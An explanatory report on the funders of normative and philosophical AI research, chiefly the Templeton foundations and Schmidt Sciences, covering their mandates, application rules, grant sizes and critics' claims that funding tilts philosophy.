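# Who funds normative and philosophical AI research, and how their priorities compare with those of AI safety funders

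## What this research is and who pays for it

Normative AI research is the study of what AI systems, and those who build and govern them, ought to do. Philosophical AI research is broader and also covers the questions AI raises about mind, knowledge, agency and moral status. University philosophers do much of this work, often with lawyers and computer scientists. They depend on a few kinds of funders for money beyond their salaries: private foundations, national research councils, their own universities, AI companies and existential-risk funders. Existential-risk funders, or safety funders for short, are philanthropies that support AI work mainly to lower the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

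### Three questions

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to find and book the cheapest flight home. A language-model agent is a system built around a language model that uses software tools to pursue a user's goal. The agent logs in to the airline's website as the customer and starts to buy a ticket. May the airline block it?

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that customers who may use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent, because the agent is only exercising the customer's right. One objection is that websites already forbid people to lend a login to a friend. The reply is that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas a website doesn't lose a customer when someone uses an agent. In return, agents would have to identify themselves and whoever authorised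 them. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to meet a concrete risk, using the least restrictive means that works.

Agents don't look at advertisements, so websites may lose revenue, but Pattison and colleagues doubt that this loss justifies a ban, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. They admit that they have no full economic plan for the websites that would lose out. They see a legal standard already forming in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

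Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, asks what would make the power of platforms legitimate. He starts from algorithmic intermediaries, his term for systems such as search engines and social media that stand between people and shape, in real time, how they deal with one another. Whoever runs such a system governs, to some degree, the people who use it. Lazar does not want to abolish that power. He thinks people can exercise it properly if they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. A company might meet the first two conditions by deleting false claims about an election under clear rules, with a right of appeal, and still face the complaint that nobody gave it the authority.

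Other writers approach the same problem from different traditions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a sociological view, arguing that legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise a decision as reasoned, attributable to someone, and open to challenge. An opaque system therefore lacks legitimacy even when its decisions are correct. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) draws on early modern Reformed political thought to argue that public power must be authorised by the governed, who keep a right to refuse. A religious foundation and a government research council would probably favour different approaches.

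Researchers also study moral status, or whether an AI system could matter morally for its own sake. Most of the debate is about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing is already enough to make people reconsider how they treat the systems they create, though it does not claim to prove that any of them do. The survey *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts such views with the work of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who worries more about seeing consciousness where there is none. That mistake could divert scarce resources to protecting systems that have no welfare, and could make AI harder to control.

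In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) try to avoid the dispute. They adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good to pursue over a life. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling anything, so a system without sentience could in principle be a person. They think no current system qualifies, and that future ones would qualify only if somebody deliberately built them to. One of the two had earlier preferred to give up Rawls's account rather than accept this conclusion, which is understandable because its consequences are strange. For example, an artificial person could copy itself at will, and it is hard to say how many votes it should then have.

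The questions about agents and platforms are normative. The question about moral status begins in philosophy of mind and becomes normative when someone asks what humans would owe a being with that status.

### What the work costs

Much of this research requires little more than a philosopher's time and access to a library. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that progress on artificial personhood depends on new evaluations, or structured tests of how AI systems behave, as well as on more philosophy. Someone has to write the code for those tests, pay for access to the models and rerun the tests when a new model comes out. The MINT Lab, Lazar's group at Johns Hopkins University, lists a research engineer on its staff alongside the philosophers.

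Here is an illustrative annual budget for a small group. The figures are invented round numbers, not any lab's accounts.

- Two postdoctoral researchers, with benefits: $180,000
- One research engineer, with benefits: $150,000
- Model access and evaluation runs: $40,000
- A workshop and travel: $30,000

That makes $400,000, which includes nothing for the professor. The university then adds overhead, a percentage charge for buildings and administration, which brings the total to $460,000 at 15 per cent or $600,000 at 50 per cent. If a funder caps overhead at 15 per cent and the university's real costs are closer to 50 per cent, the university covers the difference or discourages the application.

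Grant totals are easier to find than detailed budgets. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator gave €3.8 million to philosophers and other researchers at Bonn and Cambridge for a project on AI, fundamental rights and sustainability. The University of Bonn's *Researching Ethical AI* (2022) describes a five-year project from April 2022 with a core team of seventeen. The grant therefore averages €760,000 a year, or about €45,000 per researcher. That is unlikely to cover a full-time salary and employer's costs, so other funding presumably supports some of the team.

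The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave philosophers at Northeastern University $400,000 for two summer programmes, covering travel, lodging, meals, summer stipends, and pay for staff and speakers (Sloan Foundation, 2025). This is field-building, which means spending on workshops, fellowships and training to increase the number of people who work on a subject. It may matter a great deal in ten years, but it doesn't pay for research engineers now.

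### How money reaches a question

Donors and governments fund philosophical research in five steps: mandate, call, selection, terms of the award, and renewal. A research question can be excluded at any step.

A funder's **mandate** determines what it may spend money on. In a foundation, the mandate often comes from donor intent, meaning the founder's binding written purposes. The strictest case here is the Templeton foundations, which work under the wishes of the investor John Templeton. A mandate can also affect how a funder describes a project, as the Sloan grant shows. The recipients titled their project "Cultivating Robust AI and Society Research Capacity and Community", and Daily Nous' *Two Substantial AI-Related Grants for Northeastern University Philosophers* (2025) mentions social and ethical issues among its subjects. Sloan lists the same $400,000 grant under "AI in Science" and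 describes the trainees as people who study the use of AI in scientific research. Both descriptions may well be accurate. Still, Sloan's award to another philosopher, Eamon Duede, which Purdue University's *Latest Awards and Publications* announced, is also about science and scholarship, specifically how AI changes the norms by which disciplines produce knowledge. Sloan is therefore probably a poor fit for someone who wants to work on the voting rights of artificial persons.

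In a directed call, the funder names the questions and asks for proposals. An investigator-led grant funds a question the applicant chose. Many schemes fall in between, with a broad theme and firm conditions on who must take part. The Volkswagen Foundation built its AI programme around teams that combine engineering with the social sciences, so a philosopher working alone was ineligible. Universities run their own version, called grand-challenge schemes, which are internal competitions for large teams from several disciplines working on one public problem.

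Funders select projects in different ways. Volkswagen Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future* reports that in the programme's second round the trustees approved 8 of 17 proposals, at around €1.5 million each over three to four years. Research councils rely on academic reviewers. Some safety funders use the S-Process, which starts from several advisers' estimates of marginal utility, the good expected from each additional dollar given to a recipient.

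The award letter sets how long the money lasts, what it can be spent on and how much overhead the university may take. Under matched funding, the funder releases money only if another party also contributes, which gives that party some say over the research question. General support, which funds an organisation or lab rather than a single project, has the loosest terms, but even it can come with a direction. When three foundations, including Mercator, gave €4 million in institutional funding to a Berlin institute for internet research, HIIG (2025) announced it "with a focus on democratic change, the future of law, entrepreneurship and society".

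Funders often treat a first grant as a trial before renewing support. The Lilly Endowment, an American foundation that supports education, religion and community development, gave the University of Notre Dame's ethics institute $539,000 for planning in 2024. A year later it gave $50.8 million to develop a Christian ethical framework for AI and a network of people to use it. Daily Nous' *Notre Dame AI Ethics Project Wins $50.8 Million Grant* (2025) suggests that this may be the largest single grant ever for a project led by a philosophy professor. By comparison, Stiftung Mercator's *Committed to a resilient democracy and society* reports a total of just over €58 million for all 108 new projects the foundation approved in 2024. Funding for Mercator's Bonn and Cambridge project ends in spring 2027, if the project has kept to its dates.

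None of these steps shows a grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. Without its grant, Notre Dame's institute might still have written some of its framework, but it very likely would not have built the network.

### Who pays

Some organisations that fund this research also receive grants for it. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, placed young philosophers, anthropologists and artists in AI laboratories to work beside the engineers every day. It paid for this partly with more than $225,000 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The first fellow under that grant, the philosopher Jacob Browning, joined the New York University lab of Yann LeCun, who was then also chief scientist at Facebook AI Research. The foundation's *Transformations of the Human* describes the fellows' job as finding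 the philosophical questions hidden in the engineers' ordinary work. In Quartz's *Why tech companies need to hire philosophers*, a member of the programme wrote that they had spent most of two years trying to persuade Google, Facebook, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI to hire philosophers.

Some AI companies employ philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, and reports the suspicion that companies hire ethicists for appearances. Companies also give grants to outsiders, some of them very small. Lazar (2023), in *Google Grant*, announced $10,000 for work on the societal impact of language models and on what kind of social thing they are.

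Public grants are larger. The US National Science Foundation gave $1.47 million to launch a centre for responsible AI that plans to bring companies and academics together. Northeastern is one of several partners in the centre. NC State (2024) announced $500,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities for an AI ethics centre, a project the university had also backed with a seed grant.

| Type of funder | Founder or paymaster | Stated purpose | Typical award, or an example | Who selects |
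|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with a religious or spiritual mandate | John Templeton (Templeton foundations); the Lilly family (Lilly Endowment) | Questions within the founder's wishes; for Lilly, education, religion and community development | From about $225,000 (Berggruen) to $50.8 million (Notre Dame) | Staff and trustees |
| Science philanthropy | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Schmidt Sciences); Alfred P. Sloan (Sloan Foundation) | Scientific research, including the use of AI in science | Fellowships and project grants; $400,000 (Northeastern) | Staff, often with outside reviewers |
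| Civic or general research foundation | Stiftung Mercator; Volkswagen Foundation | Digital society and democracy; research across disciplines | €3.8 million (Bonn and Cambridge); about €1.5 million a project (Volkswagen) | Staff and trustees |
| Think tank | Nicolas Berggruen, with Templeton money | Philosophical questions inside engineering work | A fellowship in an AI lab | The institute |
| National research council or endowment | Taxpayers | Research in the public interest | $500,000 (NC State); $1.47 million (Northeastern and partners) | Academic reviewers and officials |
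| University grand-challenge scheme | The university's own budget | One public problem, several disciplines | A multi-year award to a large team | An internal panel |
| Existential-risk funder | Private donors, many with technology fortunes | A lower chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe | Project grants and general support | Grant officers or outside advisers |
| AI company | The company | Research on its own products and their effects | $10,000 (Google); a salaried post | Company staff |

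Ethics funders and safety funders often pay for the same people, so the rows are less separate than they look. *Seth Lazar*, a MINT Lab profile from the lab's years in Australia, lists projects funded by the Australian Research Council, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, OpenAI and an insurance company. According to the profile, the lab studies the moral and political philosophy of AI and sociotechnical AI safety, which combines technical work on dangerous AI behaviour with the study of the institutions and people around the system.

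Ethics and safety research also overlap in subject matter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that language models can already analyse moral problems well but act on that understanding inconsistently, and that nobody yet knows how to turn it into good conduct. They describe this problem as a priority for safety and as central to whether an AI system could be a person. An applicant planning to study it could honestly send nearly the same proposal to an ethics funder and a safety funder.

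## The Templeton foundations

John Templeton grew up in rural Tennessee, made a fortune managing mutual funds and spent much of his later life working out how to give it away while keeping control of it. He died in 2008 and left three charities: the John Templeton Foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust. People often call all three "Templeton", which matters little when discussing their purposes but can cause more trouble when filling in a form.

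### Three charities

The John Templeton Foundation is based in Pennsylvania and accepts applications worldwide. It held about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $150 million that year.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation is based in the Bahamas. Templeton founded it in 1996, according to its *Transforming lives across the world*. The foundation later helped pay for the Berggruen Institute's philosophers in AI laboratories.

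The Templeton Religion Trust, also in the Bahamas, was chartered in 1984 but has been active only since 2012. It doesn't accept unsolicited proposals; *About TRT* explains that a programme officer must first invite an applicant to send a short prospectus. The trust concentrates on religious pluralism, mysticism and the effects of religion on society, so a philosopher of AI will seldom deal with it.

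Templeton set up three foundations because he wanted to diversify his charities as an investor would, according to his granddaughter Heather Templeton Dill, who was president of the Pennsylvania foundation when she spoke to Philanthropy Roundtable (*Interview with Heather Templeton Dill & Jennifer Templeton Simpson*). He gave them all the same mission but varied their size, location, legal jurisdiction and governance. He also told a reporter for The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want political strife in one country to wipe out the work (*A Donor's Divine Intervention*, 2003). Foundation documents provided for moving the assets to another branch if a government interfered, as happened to some philanthropists in Nazi Germany.

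The charities are legally separate, but some of the same people serve in more than one of them. Templeton World Charity Foundation announced in *Francis Campbell appointed TWCF President* (2026) that Campbell, a former diplomat, would lead both of the Bahamian charities from the last quarter of 2026. John H. Templeton, a lawyer, is a member of the World Charity Foundation and of the John Templeton Foundation, where he serves on the audit committee. He also advises the Religion Trust.

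### What the donor wanted

Templeton did not want his foundation to follow the example of the Ford and MacArthur foundations. He complained that MacArthur's founders had let the trustees spend the money however they liked, so he wrote his own purposes into his foundation's governing documents, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted at length. He wanted "spiritual information" to grow as fast as medical knowledge had in the twentieth century, the world to spend at least a tenth as much on spiritual research as on all of science, and people to accept that they know less than 1 per cent of spiritual reality. Under the same documents, the foundation must "never advocate any particular religious theme or argument".

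He also required three outside auditors, whom the trustees choose from research and religious organisations, to review the grants every five years. If the auditors find that the foundation has strayed, its officials have a year to correct this, and if they fail the trustees replace them. Templeton's son Jack, who ran the foundation for two decades, said in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Dr. Jack Templeton* that staff match each grant to a specific section of the charter and that the trustees have to reread the charter every year. Jack also began requiring a donor-intent statement for every proposal the foundation funds. Jack's daughter Jennifer Templeton Simpson, who chaired the board, told Philanthropy Roundtable that she found the detail freeing because nobody wastes time "going sideways".

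Templeton World Charity Foundation's charter fixes the subjects it funds. *Core Funding Areas* lists six: big questions in science and religion, character virtues, individual freedom and free markets, genius, genetics, and voluntary family planning. The big questions receive more than 60 per cent of the money. Neither technology nor political philosophy has its own heading, so AI research has to fit under one of the six. Consciousness, intelligence and free will belong to the big questions, under the nature of the human person. The nineteen virtues that Templeton thought crucial to a purposeful life include honesty, humility, "ethics", thrift and awe.

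In its character area, the Templeton World Charity Foundation won't fund work on bad behaviour, or on the lack of a virtue, unless the project has a broader aim of promoting some virtue. For example, a philosopher who wanted to study how chatbots encourage people to lie would have to propose a study of how to encourage honesty. The two projects are similar but not the same, and someone who thinks the right response is to regulate chatbots might find the second irrelevant.

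The Pennsylvania foundation divides its grants differently, into six areas: character virtue development; life sciences; mathematical and physical sciences; public engagement; individual freedom and free markets; and religion, science and society. It updates the topics within each area from year to year.

### Applying to the John Templeton Foundation

Applicants to the John Templeton Foundation start with its *Online Funding Inquiry* (2026), which allows 4,000 characters, or roughly 600 words, for the project description. Shorter boxes cover the project's significance, outputs, outcomes and the team's capacity to succeed. Applicants must also fill in a 1,000-character box headed "Relation to Sir John Templeton's Donor Intent", which gives those proposing research on language models about 150 words to explain how it fits what Templeton wanted to fund.

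The John Templeton Foundation stopped accepting inquiries for its 2026 cycle on 15 July. According to the call that UC Santa Cruz sent to its researchers, the foundation would reply in early autumn, and invited applicants would have until 4 December to submit full proposals. Decisions are due by 9 July 2027, or earlier for select proposals. The process takes almost a year, slightly longer than the eleven months in the foundation's *Grant Calendar* for the two previous cycles. Anyone who proposed tests of a particular AI model in July 2026 would probably not get a decision until that model was out of date.

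Most people who apply to the John Templeton Foundation get nothing. The foundation reports more than 6,000 inquiries in 2026. It lists 84 new grants for the first half of 2025, which suggests about 170 a year, or fewer than 3 for every 100 inquiries. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, and new money for research on intelligence may have drawn extra applicants in 2026. In 2001 the foundation received 463 proposals and made 124 grants. Inside Philanthropy's *John Templeton Foundation* calls the funder bureaucratic but says that an organisation that fits well stands a good chance.

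According to its *Grant FAQ*, the John Templeton Foundation limits overhead to 15 per cent of direct costs. Grants often run for up to three years and occasionally for five, but never longer. The foundation typically gives no general support, and it prefers projects that have other funders.

Renewal is harder. A project leader who has already had a grant of more than $260,000 can get follow-up money only by waiting seven years or by finding more than half the cost of the new project elsewhere. Money from the World Charity Foundation or the Religion Trust doesn't count towards that half. The restriction doesn't apply if the foundation decides that the new topic is clearly distinct from the old one. So a philosopher might move easily from a grant on honesty to one on personhood, but could struggle to get more funding to maintain good tests of moral reasoning that she had spent three years building.

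Grants of up to $260,000 don't trigger the rule, and some applicants keep their requests just within that limit. Of the 74 grants outside the life sciences in the John Templeton Foundation's list for early 2025, 19 are for between $250,000 and $260,000. The foundation encourages this by setting aside a category for small studies below that amount in some of its calls.

### The Intelligence Venture

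In 2026 the John Templeton Foundation began what it calls its first Venture, a programme that cuts across all six of its funding areas. In *Intelligence*, the foundation promises more than $60 million in grants over three years. If it spends this evenly, that is about $20 million a year, or about 13 per cent of what it gave in 2025.

The Venture has four themes:

- The Story of Intelligence is about how philosophy, religion, literature and film have understood intelligence, and how it relates to agency, consciousness and personhood.
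- The Diversity of Intelligence covers cells, animals and machines, and what they might have in common.
- The Plurality of Intelligence is about groups, from bee colonies to prediction markets, and why some think well together and others badly.
- The Future of Intelligence takes in superintelligence, brain implants and genetic enhancement, and the question of who should steer.

The money therefore covers research on bees and cells as well as AI, and the foundation hasn't set a share for AI. John Templeton Foundation's *'Intelligence Everywhere' to Bring Together Scientists and Filmmakers in Santa Monica* (2026) lists six speakers for the public launch on 3 October 2026: two psychologists (one of whom studies marine mammals), a bee researcher, a behavioural biologist, a Google technologist and a screenwriter. The foundation billed none of them as a philosopher, although it expects philosophers,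 ethicists and theologians to receive grants.

Applicants must submit their proposal to one of the funding areas, each of which interprets "intelligence" more narrowly. In character virtue development, the John Templeton Foundation wants research on how AI affects intellectual virtues such as humility, attentiveness and practical wisdom, on whether virtues make groups think better, and on "the moral consequences of delegating judgment, care, or authority to intelligent systems". This last topic could cover a lot of normative AI research, though the call treats it as part of the larger question of how families, schools, workplaces and digital platforms should cultivate virtue as technology changes.

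In the area of religion, science and society, the John Templeton Foundation asks how theological and philosophical traditions have conceived of intelligence and what they can contribute to current research. Applicants must specify their conception of intelligence, "whether human, divine, or arising from other domains". The call mentions consciousness, personhood and wisdom. The foundation encourages teams to work with people in technology and business. Grants range from less than $260,000 for a small study to $2.5 million for a large collaboration that makes grants of its own.

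The link to intelligence is less clear in the individual freedom area. The 2026 headings that UC Santa Cruz relayed are educational innovations, "research at the vanguard of freedom" and "freedom catalysts", and none of them mentions intelligence. Character virtue development has a separate 2026 topic on free societies, which covers entrepreneurial virtues and how laws and incentives shape character. In the physical sciences, the topic closest to intelligence is the search for signs of technology beyond Earth. Public engagement had the strongest focus on intelligence, which all 2026 proposals for films, podcasts, books and events had to be about.

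Of the work discussed in the previous section, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of artificial persons would suit the religion area well, since personhood is one of its topics and Rawls belongs to a philosophical tradition as much as Aquinas does. Pattison and colleagues' question, whether an airline may block a customer's AI agent, fits less well. A researcher could instead ask whether people lose practical wisdom when they hand their errands to software, and submit that to the character area. Or she could present the original question as one about competition and submit it to the freedom area, where hostility to gatekeepers might help her. Either proposal could be honest, but the first would no longer be about what the airline may do.

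It is too early to judge the Venture by its grants. Most decisions from the 2026 cycle will come in 2027, and the foundation does not appear to have published any awards under the Venture's name. The closest example is a $2 million grant to the University of Notre Dame, which WVPE's *Holy Cross, ND land grants for AI* (2026) reported in November. Over three years, it will help more than fifty faculty members develop a "signature course" on the questions that rapid AI deployment raises. The grant is for teaching rather than research, and it is unclear whether the money comes from the Venture.

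### Diverse Intelligences

The Templeton World Charity Foundation was the first of the Templeton foundations to fund the subject. Its Diverse Intelligences programme supports research on human, animal and machine intelligence together, and the foundation has since chosen Princeton, Macquarie and St Andrews universities as hubs. The St Andrews hub plans to spend part of its money on small seed grants, according to the University of St Andrews' *GRCDI Selected as Global Hub for Diverse Intelligences Research by TWCF*.

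Within the programme the foundation issued "challenges", which are directed calls with a goal and lists of tasks and exclusions. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Morality in the Machine Age* is the one closest to AI ethics. Its examples are border control, power grids and algorithms that predict which criminals will reoffend, so it clearly dates from before chatbots. The worry behind it, which still applies, is that people who let machines make their moral decisions may get worse at making them, much as people who always use satellite navigation forget the way. The foundation wanted tools with the opposite effect, ones that stop to question their users, ask them to opt in and point out moral considerations they had missed.

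The foundation expected to pay for this mostly through co-funding. Companies and laboratories had plenty of money for the technical work, and the foundation would add some for the moral part. This is a sensible way to stretch a small budget, but it means that in most projects a company or laboratory would already have decided what to build.

The foundation listed four things it would not fund:

- research on fully autonomous machine intelligences
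- technology meant to replace human moral decisions with a machine's
- work on the moral status of machines, except as part of a broader study of many kinds of intelligence
- general-purpose "AI morality monitors" with no connection to a particular human choice or set of commitments

This is a substantive position in ethics. Some philosophers think that a machine could make certain moral decisions better than people do, and that it should make them, but they could not have got a grant to build one. The boundary is unclear, however, because the list of tasks also includes getting machines to act in keeping with human moral decision-making, and even giving them general capacities for morally complex situations. A project on why language models analyse moral problems well and then act inconsistently, the problem that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, might or might not have qualified, probably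 depending on whether the proposal kept a person in charge of the final choice.

Templeton World Charity Foundation addresses moral status in a separate challenge, *Beyond the Turing Test*. Written seventy years after Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, it invites research on how machines differ from humans and animals as well as how they resemble them. One of its tasks is to explore whether it could ever be wrong, for the machine's own sake, to damage a machine or turn it off. The foundation justifies the challenge by citing Templeton's wish to explore human nature and to invest early in promising fields. But it rejects projects that assume the mind consists of an immaterial substance, because it believes this assumption cuts off empirical inquiry.

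These challenges belong to a strategy that the foundation is now replacing. In November 2025 Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Requests Bold Research Ideas to Help Shape Its Next Set* (2025) invited anyone in the world to send a pitch of a few hundred words by 13 February 2026. The foundation expected to develop three or four priorities from these pitches, each worth $5 million to $20 million over five to seven years, or $15 million to $80 million in total. Nick Higgs, the vice president in charge, wanted ideas that other funders might find too odd, though he ruled out pseudoscience and said that independent experts would review every grant. He also said that the foundation favours "holistic science", which it defines as the opposite of reductive materialism, the view that physical parts explain everything.

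The foundation doesn't seem to have announced its choices yet. It may be waiting for Campbell, its new president. The subjects Higgs described don't include AI, but he said that ideas could be on any theme that suited the mission. A question about machine minds would fit easily under what it means to be human.

### Three grants on AI and character

Three recent awards, all from the character virtue areas, give a better sense than the calls do of what the Templeton foundations fund in AI.

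Purdue University has a $3,591,675 grant for "Enhancing Character Virtues with AI Conversational Agents: Beyond Short-Term Subjective Well-Being", a project led by Louis Tay. It is the second-largest character grant in the John Templeton Foundation's list for early 2025. As the title suggests, the project studies whether talking to a chatbot can improve people's character, not just their short-term mood. The two can conflict, since a chatbot that flatters its users may well improve their mood while making them less humble.

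The University of California, Irvine has a $257,797 grant for Anna Leshinskaya's project, "Moral virtues and human flourishing in the age of AI". The amount is just under the threshold for unrestricted renewal. The title suggests a more general question about which virtues people need to live well alongside AI, and how AI affects them.

The third grant went from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to a team at Oxford led by Lionel Tarassenko. The foundation's *Generation AI* gives the amount as $236,995 for eighteen months from May 2026. The team wants to find out which features of AI systems help children form good habits, including critical thinking, wisdom, mutual understanding and loving relationships. It believes that developers have little good evidence about AI and child development. It plans to review the existing evidence, create measures of how well children are flourishing while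 they use a platform, and build prototype software for running trials quickly.

Someone has to settle the philosophical question of how to weigh conflicting virtues before the Oxford team can measure flourishing. If an AI tutor makes a twelve-year-old more independent-minded and less inclined to obey her parents, for example, the measure has to count that as a gain, a loss or some of each. Templeton's list of virtues is a starting point, and most people would agree with most of it, but it includes no rule for resolving such conflicts.

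All three projects are about how AI affects the character of its users. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none is about what AI companies should be allowed to do or who should have authority over those companies. If a chatbot makes children worse at thinking for themselves, its designers can change it, schools can teach better habits, or governments can restrict the product. The Oxford project is aimed mainly at designers.

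### Does the money tilt philosophy?

Critics have objected to Templeton's influence for decades, since long before it extended to AI. Paul Kurtz, a secularist philosopher at the State University of New York at Buffalo, said that Templeton wanted to bring scientists and religious people together "in a hallelujah chorus of sorts". Christianity Today's *The $1 Billion Handoff* includes his remark and a friendlier view from Joel Carpenter, provost of Calvin College, which had received Templeton money. Carpenter said that Templeton's own theology was eclectic and that he had pushed for grants to include many religions. He added that the people most interested in science and religion tend to be traditional Christians.

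Carpenter meant this as a defence of the foundation, or at least as an explanation, but it partly supports Kurtz. A funder can be open to applicants of every faith and none and still fund mostly believers, because most of the applicants are believers.

The biologist Jerry Coyne went further, telling the science writer Mitchell Waldrop that the foundation aims to remove the wall between religion and science and to use the prestige of science to validate religion. The encyclopaedia entry *John Templeton Foundation* contrasts this with statements from grantees such as the psychologist John Cacioppo and the astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, who said they had never felt pressure to reach conclusions friendly to religion.

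Coyne and the grantees could all be right, since Coyne's accusation is about the foundation's aims and the grantees described how it treated them. A funder that chooses the topic and then the grantee has little need to pressure the grantee afterwards.

The best example in ethics is probably a $10 million grant to the University of Notre Dame, which the university describes in *Jenkins Center for Virtue Ethics receives grant to advance love-based ethical framework* as its largest ever from Templeton. The grant is for developing a "love ethic", which grounds moral status in dignity and bases ethical reasoning on love between persons. Meghan Sullivan, the philosopher who leads the project, contrasts it with cost-benefit analysis, which she thinks neglects love, dignity and awe. The university and its partners will apply the framework to several subjects, including AI.

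Sullivan presumably believed this before anyone paid her to develop it, so there is no reason to think the grant changed her mind. But the grant also pays for fellowships, workshops and two global conferences, and the fellows are to work out the theory's foundations. A graduate student who thinks cost-benefit analysis is basically correct would be a poor fit for a fellowship. In ten years, the grant will very likely have increased the number of philosophers writing about AI and love without anyone having to change their views.

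However, *Beyond the Turing Test* excludes immaterial minds, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to promote religion covertly. Lazar has had two Templeton grants, and his work on the legitimacy of platforms does not depend on religious premises. The foundation also pays for secular political philosophy. Its early 2025 list includes $1.6 million for Ralf Bader at Fribourg to assess trade-offs between liberty, well-being and equality, and $3.2 million for a research consortium in philosophy, politics and economics at Chapel Hill.

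That list suggests a conservative, free-market tilt that Kurtz and Coyne didn't mention. In those six months, the John Templeton Foundation made fifteen grants for individual freedom and free markets, worth about $25.9 million. One is called "Accelerating Classical Liberal Research Across Divides". Inside Philanthropy describes grantees as closely aligned with the foundation's conservative, religious and philosophical interests. For normative AI research, the conservatism may matter as much as the religion. A philosopher who wants to argue for public ownership of AI companies could present her work as a study of civic virtue, but she would have trouble showing that it fits the donor's intent.

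Testimony from both sides does not settle the separate question of whether the money changes what philosophers conclude. Grantees may soften a conclusion without noticing, and critics may attribute a philosopher's long-held view to the funding. A fair test would compare what funded philosophers argued before and after their grants with what similar applicants argued after the foundation turned them down. The foundation is best placed to run this test because it has thousands of rejected inquiries on file.

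## Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy in 2024. The non-profit funds research on AI and computing, space, biology, climate and how science works. Both donors are alive, so staff can consult them about their priorities instead of relying on a charter like John Templeton's.

According to its *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences is a subsidiary of the couple's foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The fund gave away $244.1 million in 2024, up from $37 million in 2020, according to Granted AI, a grants database. If the 2024 figure is right, the fund gives about 60 per cent more a year than the John Templeton Foundation. Philosophers presumably get very little of this money, since none of Schmidt Sciences' five research centres is meant for them. The three programmes relevant to this report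 all come under AI and computing.

Schmidt became rich through Google, which makes many of the products whose ethics these researchers study. A philosopher he funds might conclude that search engines have too much power over what people read, or that companies are building AI too quickly, and either conclusion would count against Google's business. James Manyika, who chairs the AI2050 programme with Schmidt, is also currently a senior vice president at Google.

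### AI2050

The Schmidts launched AI2050 in 2022 through Schmidt Futures, their earlier philanthropic organisation. They committed $125 million over five years, according to Schmidt Sciences. The programme gives fellowships to individual researchers. It starts from a thought experiment: if AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050, which problems must people have solved? Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, gives ten answers.

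None of the ten is purely normative, but six have a large normative part:

- Problem 3 is about keeping powerful AI safe and aligned with people, which raises the question of whose values it should follow.
- Problem 6 is about who gets to take part in developing AI and who benefits, especially among countries and groups that are now left out.
- Problem 7 covers responsible research and deployment, such as when to publish a result or release a model openly.
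- Problem 8 is about competition and cooperation between countries and companies, including the governance of autonomous weapons.
- Problem 9 asks how governments and other institutions should adapt.
- Problem 10 is what it means to be human in the age of AI.

Fairness also comes up in problem 2, which includes biased systems, and in problem 5, which includes who gains economically. Only problem 1 (making AI more capable) and problem 4 (using it for science and other great challenges) give a moral philosopher little to do.

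Manyika words nine of the ten problems as things people will have "solved", meaning they have made dramatic advances or are staying well ahead of them. This wording suits cyber-security better than problem 10, which is how to live wisely and well once nobody needs to work. He takes that problem from the economist John Maynard Keynes. His examples don't include the moral status of AI systems. The closest is "human exceptionalism", under problem 10, and someone working on artificial persons would probably have to start there.

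Schmidt Sciences doesn't accept unsolicited proposals. AI2050 appears to find its fellows through nominations, while the other two programmes hold open calls. Reputation and contacts therefore probably matter more for philosophers seeking funding here than at the John Templeton Foundation, where anyone can apply.

Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced up to $12 million for 25 fellows over two years, and Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million for 28 fellows over three. The average total per fellow rose from about $480,000 to about $640,000, but the average per year fell from about $240,000 to about $215,000. Fellows can also apply for extra money to collaborate or to cover unusual computing needs. One of the 17 collaborations up to late 2025 was an international seminar for philosophers who work on normative aspects of AI. AI2050 has also given $50,000 to the MINT Lab.

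John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed work on human rights, participation and a right to human decisions. The right to human decisions is the most contentious of these. Suppose software is better than judges at predicting which defendants will turn up for trial. A defendant with this right could still insist on a judge, and some defendants would stay in jail because the judge got it wrong. Defenders of the right have to explain why it is important enough to justify those mistakes. One answer is that people are owed a decision from someone who can listen to them and take responsibility.

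Schmidt Sciences reviews thousands of proposals a year. According to its FAQs, it may use AI tools to help evaluate them, under contracts that keep the text out of other companies' training data. It is unclear whether a right to a human decision would entitle an applicant to have a person read the whole proposal or only to have a person sign the rejection.

David Danks, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, is one of six AI2050 senior fellows in 2026. He has $1 million over three years to study how AI changes human values while people try to build those values into AI, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. He plans to produce practical guidance on design and governance as well as theory. For example, people might start using AI to write their condolence letters and, after ten years, no longer mind whether a friend wrote the letter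 himself. They would have lost something by their old values but not by their new ones. If the aim is for AI to be beneficial, Danks has to find a way to choose between these two judgments or explain how to proceed without choosing.

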